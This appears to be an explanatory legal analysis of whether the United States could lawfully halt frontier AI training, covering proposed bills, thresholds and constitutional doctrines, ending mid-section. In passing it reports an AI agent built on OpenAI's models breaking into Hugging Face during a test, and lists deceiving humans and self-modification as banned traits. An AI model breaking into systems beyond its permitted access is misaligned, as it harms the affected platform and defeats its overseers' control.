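# Could the United States Legally Halt AI Development? Court Challenges, Constitutional Limits and Feasibility

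## What a national halt would order, and how American courts review it

A national halt on AI development is a federal order that stops the training of AI systems above a stated size, temporarily or permanently. The United States has never issued one. In September 2026, a senator and a representative introduced a bill to impose one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 (the Ban Act). If Congress enacted it, AI companies would almost certainly sue. Judges would have to decide whether the federal government has the power to stop such training, whether training an AI model counts as speech under the First Amendment, whether the government must compensate companies for their losses, and how far inspectors and prosecutors may go in enforcing the order.

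People called for a halt before anyone had worked out whether it would be lawful. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but they named no legal basis for one. John Villasenor, who teaches law and engineering at UCLA, raised the free-speech objection the same year. In 2024 the policy analyst Will Rinehart pointed out that advocates of a pause still had not explained what law would support it. Mark and Scher analyzed the question more fully in 2025, including whether the numbers inside a trained model are speech at all.

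### Training runs, weights and thresholds

Those numbers come from a training run, the computation that produces an AI model from data. A language model starts as a huge set of numbers with roughly random values. Thousands of chips then work through a vast body of text. At each step, the software has the model predict the next fragment of text, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The numbers saved at the end of training are the model's weights, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model or train it further. Fine-tuning is a short additional run that adapts a finished model to a task or changes how it responds.

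Legislators who want to reach only the largest systems need a measure that a company can check before it starts training. Most have settled on a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a law applies. Engineers estimate that number with a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments (tokens) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under a threshold of 10^25. Training a model with a trillion weights on the same text takes about 9 × 10^25, well over the threshold. If 10,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would need about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations.

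Compute measures danger only indirectly. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated, and drafters tend to let an official change it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, an earlier proposal reproduced in ETO AGORA (2025), sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and lets a cabinet secretary propose a new definition by rule.

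### The Ban Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the Senate version of the Ban Act (S. 5493) on September 23, 2026. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. The House bill generally covers AI systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, a threshold that the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year (The Standard, 2026).

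The pause would last until that department had its full staff and had put the required safety rules in place. Until then, no one could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. Because the threshold applies to the system and not to each training run, even a few hours of fine-tuning to repair a security flaw would seem to break the law if the model was already above 10^25. Products already on sale could apparently stay on sale. Casar said, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," according to Scripps News in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

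The pause has no end date either. Its length would depend on how quickly a president nominated a secretary, the Senate confirmed one, Congress funded the department, and the department hired staff and wrote its rules. A president who wanted to prolong the pause could do so by moving slowly.

Even then, companies would have less freedom than before. According to Scripps News, developers of advanced AI could operate only under a federal charter, and regulators could inspect their systems, enter their facilities and question their staff. (States normally charter American companies; national banks are the familiar exception.) The department's rules would also require firms to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The department could order a dangerous system off the internet,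 or order its developer to modify or disable it (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026).

The pause comes with a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, which is defined by ability instead of computation. The sponsors changed their description of it within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", along with systems that someone could easily modify to do so. By September 23 the sponsors' definition, which Common Dreams quoted in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, required a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. A model that only matches human performance on many tasks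 falls under the earlier wording but not the later one, and one could argue that such models already exist.

The bill would also ban systems with what Casar called "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar has stressed that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. These bans would be much harder to comply with than the pause, because a developer can count operations before a training run begins but can't be sure then whether the finished model will be able to deceive people.

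Certain company decision-makers who recklessly violate the law, and individuals acting outside any company, could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, Tom's Guide reported. Recklessness in criminal law generally means that a person knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, so prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive intended to build superintelligence. Other violators could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, according to The Standard. A company could forfeit assets and intellectual property associated with a violation, lose its charter, and have to surrender its technology, presumably including the weights, to the federal government for destruction. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) defines as legal action that dissolves a company and ends its business permanently.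 Sanders said he modeled the penalties on the laws against developing nuclear weapons.

### Two narrower bills

Two other bills date from July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Each would let an official stop a particular company or system, but neither would halt the industry.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) comes from Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer and include published descriptions of models, risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules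 for advanced AI* (2026). It applies only to developers training models above 10^26 operations, ten times the Ban Act's figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The trillion-weight model in the example above would fall under the Ban Act but not the FRONTIER Act. The bill comes closest to a halt in letting the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* A company that defied the order could face civil or criminal penalties.

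Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The Department of Homeland Security would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, under rules due 90 days after enactment. The bill sets its size threshold in dollars rather than computing operations, covering a system only if the computing for its training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud companies' rates. An operator that offers the system to others is covered only if it also took in at least $500 million from it the year before. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Fines would run up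 to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

This bill probably would not have covered the breach that prompted it. It applies only to incidents that happen outside structured testing and to systems that companies offer to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside an OpenAI test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The two narrower bills would present courts with a different sort of case. A company fighting a suspension under the FRONTIER Act could dispute the evidence and argue that its own work presented no imminent risk. That argument would be of little use against the Ban Act's pause, which applies to everyone above the threshold whether or not anyone has found their work dangerous, so the company would have to challenge the statute itself.

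### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills had become law at the start of December 2026. The Ban Act is still in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The AI Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants it passed before the session ends. Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act. The outline she released on November 19 would let states keep AI laws stricter than the federal one, but she has not yet released the full text.

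Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the Congress ends. Unless one of these passes in the last weeks of the session, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under a new number in January 2027.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress by then, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Rep. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original backer of the Ban Act, wants the party to put a pause on advanced AI development at the top of its agenda from the first day. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on the most advanced models, but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

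Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he would not "stifle" the growth of AI, could veto whatever passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators with full attendance. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

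### How a court would take up a halt

Federal courts decide actual disputes and do not advise on pending bills, so no judge could rule on the Ban Act until Congress had enacted it and someone with standing had sued. Standing, the right to bring the case, requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, trace it to the defendant's conduct, and show that a ruling would probably remedy it. A laboratory with chips under contract and a training run above 10^25 scheduled would easily meet this test. A cloud company that lost the contract would probably meet it too. A member of the public who wanted a better chatbot would have a weaker claim.

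The same rule is an obstacle to the opposite lawsuit, in which someone who fears a catastrophe asks a judge to order a halt. Everyone shares that danger, and courts normally decline to treat a shared danger as a personal injury.

A company could challenge the ban in court without first starting a prohibited training run and being indicted. Courts hear such challenges from plaintiffs who intend to do what a law prohibits and face a credible threat of prosecution. A new ban with a department to enforce it would create that threat.

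A court's review depends on whether the halt came from a statute or an executive order. If Congress enacted a statute, either with the president's signature or over a veto, the judge asks whether the Constitution gives Congress power over the subject and whether the law violates anyone's rights. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it can bind private companies only as far as the Constitution or a statute allows. The judge must therefore ask whether the president had the authority to issue the order, and can strike it down for lack of authority without considering free speech or property rights. A valid statute also overrides an executive order, so Executive Order 14409, in which the Trump administration ruled out mandatory licensing before new models are released, could not block the Ban Act's approval requirement if the bill became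 law.

If the Ban Act became law, companies could challenge both the pause, which Congress itself would impose, and the rules that the new department would write later. They could also argue that the rules exceeded the department's powers or that the department had failed to give adequate reasons for them.

When the claim is that a law violates a right, the outcome often turns on how hard the judge looks at the government's reasons. Courts have three main levels of scrutiny:

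- **Rational-basis review** is the most lenient. A law stands if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, and the challenger has to show that it is not. Courts use it for ordinary economic regulation, and the government nearly always wins.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** commonly applies to laws that burden speech for reasons unconnected with its content. The government must show that the law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than needed.
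- **Strict scrutiny** is the hardest test, and commonly applies to laws that single out speech for what it expresses. The government must prove a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive.

The 10^25 threshold would be much harder to defend under strict scrutiny than under rational-basis review. Under rational-basis review, government lawyers would need little more than a plausible link between very large training runs and danger. Under strict scrutiny, they would have to justify the number itself and explain why a milder alternative would not be enough, such as a tenfold higher threshold or a power to suspend one dangerous developer at a time. Challengers could point to the FRONTIER Act, which has both.

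A full lawsuit can take years, but a halt would have its effect within months. The first major dispute would therefore be over a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a law or government action while the lawsuit continues. The company asking for one must show that it is likely to win the case and that, without the injunction, it will suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The judge also weighs the hardship on each side and the public interest.

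In a lawsuit over a halt, both sides could claim irreparable harm. A company barred from training would fall behind foreign rivals and might never recover damages from the government for the lost months. The government would answer that an injunction against the halt would let the company finish the model Congress wanted to prevent, and that nobody can recall the model's weights once copies circulate. The losing side can appeal the ruling immediately, and the higher court can pause an injunction while it considers the appeal.

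## What Congress may prohibit, and how precisely it must write the law

Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, so lawyers defending a halt would first have to name one that covers AI training. They would almost certainly choose the power to regulate commerce "with foreign Nations, and among the several States". Selling access to a chatbot nationwide is plainly commerce of that kind. It would be harder to justify regulating a model that nobody sells, such as one a laboratory trains on its own chips, in one state, only to help its own researchers.

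### Training for private use

The Supreme Court settled a similar question about wheat in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). A 1938 law let the government limit how much wheat each farm could grow, to keep prices up. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, was allowed to plant 11.1 acres and planted 23. He refused to pay the $117.11 penalty and argued that Congress had no power over wheat that never left his farm. The justices unanimously ruled that Congress could regulate him, however small his own effect on the market, because of the combined effect of all farmers in his position. A farmer who grows his own wheat buys less of it, and if many farmers do the same, the price falls.

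*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) applied the same reasoning to an outright ban. Diane Monson grew six cannabis plants for her own medical use, as California law allowed, and federal agents destroyed them. She and another patient, Angel Raich, sued and lost, 6 to 3. The majority held that Congress needed only a rational basis for believing that home-grown cannabis, taken as a whole, substantially affected the national market. It found one because some of the crop was likely to leak into that market and officers could not tell it apart from cannabis sold by dealers.

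This reasoning applies well to model weights. A laboratory that uses its own model doesn't buy a competitor's, and weights trained for private use can reach the market as soon as someone copies them. Even a hobbyist who fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at home would be in much the same position as Monson and would have trouble avoiding *Raich*. Anyone can download that model's weights, but it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so fine-tuning it would be modifying a covered system under the Ban Act.

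In a 2024 discussion summarized in Brookings' *Constitutional Constraints on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein said that nothing about developing a model is specific to any one state. He thought Congress should be able to override state rules on development, but not state rules on how people use the models. He was discussing conflicts between state and federal law, but his point about development also supports treating training as a national activity.

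The commerce power has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools. Five justices held that having a gun near a school was not an economic activity. The government had argued that violent crime harms education and that poor education harms the economy, but the majority thought such reasoning would let Congress regulate anything. Congress then limited the ban to guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it. Drafters of a halt could add similar wording about chips, because almost any cluster big enough for 10^25 operations contains parts that crossed a state or national border.

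A court would probably reject a company's argument that the halt is about preventing a catastrophe and has little to do with trade. In *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States* (1964), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on racial discrimination in hotels as a regulation of commerce, even though Congress had passed it largely because such discrimination was wrong.

*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) would help challengers even less. Five justices agreed that the commerce power did not allow Congress to make people buy health insurance, because people who had bought nothing were not engaged in commerce. (The Court upheld the requirement as a tax.) A company with a training run under way is already engaged in an activity, which a halt would prohibit.

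### Would a treaty add anything?

The Ban Act would require the new department to work with the State Department toward international agreements banning superintelligence, Roll Call reported. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, but it can give Congress power that it would otherwise lack. Early in the twentieth century, lower courts struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds as beyond Congress's powers. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920).

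The commerce power probably covers a halt already, so a treaty would mostly matter if the Court narrowed that power, and even then it would offer incomplete protection. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had spread chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of her husband's lover, causing a minor thumb burn. The Court threw out the conviction without deciding how far the treaty power goes. It held that Congress must speak clearly before a court will read such a law to cover local crimes that states normally prosecute. Three justices would have held the law unconstitutional as applied to her. If Congress wanted a law based on an AI treaty to cover a hobbyist with downloaded model weights, it would need to say so explicitly.

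A treaty could not override the Bill of Rights. *Reid v. Covert* (1957) concerned Clarice Covert, who had killed her husband, an American airman, on a base in England. Under an agreement with Britain, an American military court tried her without a jury. The Supreme Court ruled the trial unconstitutional, and four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress from the Constitution's limits. A halt agreed with China would face the same free-speech and property claims as one Congress adopted alone.

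### A threshold that changes every year

The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, which cannot hand it to anyone else. Congress can let an agency work out the details of a law as long as the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This rule is easy to satisfy, and the Supreme Court has not used it to strike down a federal statute since 1935, when it did so twice.

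The Court confirmed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that the rule is easy to satisfy. Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission sets the rate every quarter, and the statute doesn't specify a maximum. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that Congress had given the commission an unlimited power to tax. The Court disagreed, 6 to 3, because Congress had told the commission to collect what was "sufficient" to support services that met certain criteria. The majority read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

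If a commission can change a rate four times a year, a secretary can presumably change a compute threshold once a year. The statute's guidance would matter more than the frequency of changes. Congress could tell the secretary to adjust the number as training methods improve, so that it keeps covering models about as capable as those that 10^25 operations produced in 2026, and that instruction would easily survive a court challenge. A bare instruction to "adjust" the number would be weaker, although judges would probably look for a purpose in the rest of the statute. Congress would also have a practical reason to be specific, because a secretary who disliked the halt could raise the threshold until it covered nobody.

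Each change would also alter what counts as a crime. The closest precedent is *Touby v. United States* (1991), in which a couple made a drug that the attorney general had temporarily banned. They argued that only Congress could create a crime. The justices unanimously upheld their convictions because the statute required the attorney general to find an "imminent hazard to the public safety" and to consider factors such as the pattern of abuse. The Court did not decide whether Congress must give more guidance for criminal rules than for ordinary regulation. A careful drafter would assume that it must and give the secretary a similar list of factors.

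The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require Congress to approve any new definition that the energy secretary wrote, according to Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site. That nearly eliminates the delegation problem, but Congress would have to vote again whenever the number needed changing.

Any such department would have difficulty acting quickly, as Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D*. An agency that puts identical questions to ten or more companies must first get approval from the White House budget office. They estimate that this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 when the budget office's 60-day review is included. Agencies normally must also publish a proposed rule and take comments on it. They can skip that step for good cause, and a 2012 government survey found that they had issued about a third of their rules without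 notice. But judges read the exception narrowly. During the Covid pandemic, a federal judge struck down the mask requirement on public transportation partly because health officials had not justified skipping public comment. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these procedures. Under the Ban Act, a delay would also lengthen the pause.

### Which trigger is too vague?

A criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids, and it must not leave that decision to police and prosecutors. A law that fails either requirement violates the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, and a court can refuse to enforce it.

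A developer trying to obey both the pause and the permanent ban would have to examine, phrase by phrase, the conditions that trigger each one. The table uses the operation count reported by The Standard and the definition of superintelligence quoted by Common Dreams.

| Wording | What the developer must work out | Can it do so before training? |
|---|---|---|
| "at least 10²⁵" | The size of the model and of its training data | Yes, by arithmetic |
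| "integer or floating-point operations" | Whether abandoned runs count, or the computing used to generate training text with another model | Mostly, and it can leave a margin for doubt |
| "exceeds" | On which tests, and by how much | No |
| "human" | Whether to compare the system with an average adult, a specialist or the best person alive | Only if the law chooses one |
| "cognitive performance and capabilities" | What the system does, and also what it could do with better instructions or tools | No |
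| "most domains" | Which list of domains to use, and whether chess counts as much as medicine | Only if the law supplies a list |

The operation-count threshold should survive a vagueness challenge. Engineers and accountants routinely deal with the kind of uncertainty it leaves, and a company unsure whether an abandoned training run counts can stay further below the threshold.

The definition of superintelligence is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Court struck down a law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, because no grocer could know what price a jury would later think unreasonable. Similarly, a developer could not be sure what a jury would count as "most domains".

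The government would have good answers to a vagueness challenge. The Court has long accepted criminal laws that depend on a matter of degree, including antitrust law's ban on unreasonable restraints of trade. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) struck down a sentencing law that lengthened prison terms for people whose earlier crimes posed "a serious potential risk" of injury. But the Court objected mainly because judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime, and it saw much less trouble with risk standards that juries apply to what a defendant actually did. A jury in a superintelligence case would be judging an actual model and its test results. The Court also tolerates more vagueness in business regulation, because companies can hire lawyers and ask the regulator for guidance, and in laws that require a guilty state of mind. The Ban Act reserves its prison terms for reckless violations,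 and an executive who has told investors that superintelligence is two years away would have trouble claiming not to have foreseen it.

Even with a recklessness requirement, a jury would not know whether "human" means an average person or an expert. The most dangerous systems would probably qualify on any reading, so their developers would have a weak vagueness claim. Developers of models near the line would have a stronger one, and there may be plenty of such models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have the traits that the bill would ban. If that is right, prosecutors could choose among many possible defendants, which is the second thing the vagueness rule is meant to prevent.

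Congress could fix most of this by having the department name the tests, the human comparison group and the passing scores. It would have to grant that authority expressly, because since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) judges no longer defer to an agency just because a statute is ambiguous. Congress can still authorize an agency to define a term. Congress could also require several traits at once. The 2025 bill, in the text at ETO AGORA, covers only systems that exhibit "all of the characteristics" on a list, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The list includes the ability to operate autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives. It still includes matching or exceeding people "across most domains or tasks", but a model would no longer qualify on that ground alone.

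### A model that turns out better than expected

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 110 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so this run would take about 9.9 × 10^24 operations. That is 1 percent below the Ban Act's threshold, so the pause wouldn't apply.

The finished model is much better than anyone predicted. On tests covering 100 domains, it beats the average adult in 80 and specialists in 40. The company has built an artificial superintelligence if "human" means an average adult, but a legal product if it means a specialist.

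The company did not commit a reckless violation by training the model, because nobody there knew of a serious risk that it would turn out this way. Its position changes if it now releases the model or trains it further, because its executives know the test scores. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders summarized the ban as forbidding anyone to "develop or deploy" superintelligence, with the new department supervising the destruction of any superintelligence.

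The pause could later apply to the company's system too. The system is only 10^23 operations below the threshold, enough to train the model on about 150 billion more tokens. The secretary might also lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24 the next year. The Constitution bars laws that punish people for acts that were legal when they did them, so nobody could go to prison for the original run. But the law could cover later fine-tuning or a first release during the pause, because either would be new conduct.

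A company that chooses not to test the model at all takes a legal risk, because courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. But a company that tested very little would be hard to prosecute for recklessness. A ban that depends on what a model can do therefore needs a separate duty to test, with its own penalty.

### Laws aimed at one company

The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, laws in which a legislature declares particular people guilty and punishes them without a trial. Courts have generally assumed that the rule protects companies. To win, a company must show that the law both singles it out and punishes it. Judges decide whether something is punishment by asking whether it resembles historical punishments, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether Congress meant to punish.

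Technology companies have tended to lose when they argue that a law singles them out for punishment. In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company. The law named Kaspersky, but the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2018 that Congress was acting to protect government networks from possible Russian intrusion, not to punish the company. In 2020 a federal judge in Texas rejected a similar claim from Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, over a law that limited federal purchases of its products and federal contracts with companies that used them.

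Both companies had lost only business connected with the government, and a halt would go much further. The nearer comparison is the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Washington appeals court found no bill of attainder there either, since ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling. (The Supreme Court later upheld the law on free-speech grounds without considering attainder.)

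Companies have won court challenges to laws meant to punish them. After a leak shut down a nuclear plant near New York City in 2000, the state legislature barred its owner, Consolidated Edison, from passing the cost of the shutdown on to customers. A federal appeals court struck down that law in 2002 because it punished the company for past conduct.

The Ban Act names no company and applies to future conduct, so an attainder claim against it would almost certainly fail. Even the "corporate death penalty" would raise no attainder problem if a court or an agency imposed it after finding a violation. But a law that dissolved OpenAI by name in response to an incident like the Hugging Face breach would face a serious attainder claim.

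A company that the department singled out would rely on equal protection instead. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot easement from a homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbors. The Court allowed her to sue on the theory that the village had no rational reason for treating her differently. Mark and Scher think such claims are very unlikely to succeed against an AI regulator, but they advise the regulator to document each company's failures in case it denies some developers more often than others.

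### The hearing a company is owed

The government normally has to give notice and a fair hearing before it takes away someone's property, but not before it imposes a general rule. When Colorado officials raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent, one owner demanded a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that none was required, because people affected by a general rule have to seek their remedy through politics. No laboratory could therefore insist on a hearing before the Ban Act's industry-wide pause began.

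A decision about one company can require a hearing, but the company must first show that it has an interest the law protects. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a professor with a one-year contract was not entitled to a hearing when his university declined to renew it, because he had only a hope of being rehired and not "a legitimate claim of entitlement". A first-time applicant for an AI charter would be in Roth's position if the statute left the decision to the department's discretion. If the statute promised a charter to anyone who met certain requirements, an applicant that claimed to meet them could demand a hearing. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to recognize a protected interest in a model that does not exist yet, though money already spent on preparation might support one. They recommend stating in the law when the entitlement begins, and letting licenses expire unless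 renewed.

A company that already had a charter would have a much stronger claim. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a Georgia clergyman stood to lose his driver's license after an accident because he had no insurance and had not posted security for the damage. The Court held that the state first had to hold a hearing on whether he was likely to be liable. Mark and Scher infer that an AI company may be entitled to a hearing before it loses its license. This is hard to reconcile with their executive summary, which calls due-process concerns about licensing "negligible". Those concerns do seem unlikely to invalidate a whole licensing law, but a regulator that skipped the hearing could easily lose an individual case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, posted a version of the analysis as Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) and cautioned that the subject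 was outside its team's expertise.

How much of a hearing the company gets depends on the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Judges weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of that procedure. Leaving ten thousand chips idle during a suspended training run would cost $480,000 a day, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each. The risk of a mistake is also considerable when the evidence is a forecast about an unfinished model.

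In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterward. In 1908, the Court let Chicago seize spoiled poultry from a cold-storage warehouse without a prior hearing, and Mark and Scher reason that uncontrollable AI would be far more dangerous than bad food. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" seems designed for this exception. The comparison is imperfect because the warehouse could sue for damages if the inspectors were wrong, while an AI company might have no such claim against the federal government. Judges would therefore have reason to insist on a prompt hearing after the suspension.

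A legally "prompt" decision can still take longer than an AI training run. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court approved a process in which a suspended bank official might wait 90 days for a decision after asking for a hearing. The 10,000-chip run described earlier would take 29 days.

The department might also want to keep its evidence secret, particularly if intelligence agencies had supplied it. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that officials could withhold classified material but had violated due process by failing to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the president acted.

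## What a president could order without a new law

On April 8, 1952, hours before steelworkers were due to strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The United States was fighting in Korea, and Truman believed a stoppage would leave its troops short of weapons. The companies sued, and eight weeks after the order the Supreme Court ruled for them, 6 to 3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

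Justice Hugo Black wrote that Truman's seizure order needed a basis in a statute or the Constitution and had neither. Black did not think the president's command of the armed forces let him seize private factories at home to keep them running. Two statutes did allow seizures under certain conditions, but Truman's lawyers conceded that he had not met those conditions. They called the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act, too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress had also considered allowing seizures to deal with strikes in 1947 and rejected the idea.

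Courts now rely mainly on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends heavily on circumstances. Power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress, and Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category.

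If a president ordered a national halt today, relying only on the Constitution, the order would probably start in the zone of twilight, since Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden a halt. It would still be weak, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce, and a president who told private companies what they could train would be using that power without Congress's permission. The president could safely stop only the government's own training runs, such as those at the national laboratories.

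A modest AI safety law such as the FRONTIER Act could weaken a president's legal authority to order a halt. If it were enacted, AI companies could argue that Congress had considered how to stop dangerous development and had chosen a narrow power to suspend individual companies. On that view, a president who stopped all companies would be acting against the will of Congress, which is the category where Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest.

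### How judges read a broad old law

A president who wanted a halt would therefore look for a statute. None mentions AI training runs, so the president's lawyers would have to find the power in general language that Congress wrote for other problems. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance, and a merely possible reading of the statute is not enough.

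The Court applied this idea to evictions in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had stopped landlords from evicting many tenants during the Covid pandemic, reasoning that evicted people would spread the virus. It relied on a 1944 law that lets health officials make rules needed to keep disease from crossing state lines. The law gives examples, including fumigation, disinfection and pest extermination. Six justices thought the examples showed that the law covered measures aimed directly at disease, and that Congress would have been much clearer if it had meant to give the agency control over rental housing.

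Five months later, in *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Court blocked a rule that required employers with at least 100 workers to have them vaccinated or tested weekly. The rule covered about 84 million people. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, had authority to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions", but the majority saw Covid as a risk that people also faced at home, at school and at sporting events. OSHA had never imposed a similar rule in its 50 years.

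*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) was the first majority opinion to call this reasoning the major questions doctrine. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set pollution limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had traditionally based these limits on equipment or methods that would make a plant cleaner. In 2015 it set limits that assumed utilities would shift some electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for another 6-to-3 majority, accepted that the word "system" could cover this shift, but held that such a large decision required "clear congressional authorization".

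A halt based on an old statute would have every feature that troubled the majority in these cases. It would stop much of a large industry, no president has ordered one, and the available laws mostly concern foreign enemies, military supplies and exports.

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court took another advantage away from government lawyers by overruling *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). Under *Chevron*, judges had for 40 years accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. *Loper Bright* began when herring fishermen objected to paying for the federal observers on their boats, a charge the fishing statute did not clearly authorize.

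That ruling matters less when Congress has expressly left a decision to an official's judgment. Several of the laws below let the president act as he "deems" necessary. A judge would still give that judgment considerable weight, but would decide independently what kinds of action the statute allows. The Commerce Department, for example, could expect a judge to give some weight to its finding that advanced chips are scarce, but much less to its view that the power to distribute scarce chips includes the power to forbid their use.

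### The emergency-powers law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most American economic sanctions. It lets a president who declares a national emergency "prevent or prohibit" a wide range of dealings in property, including its use, without a prior vote in Congress. Congress can end the emergency only by passing a law, which the president could veto.

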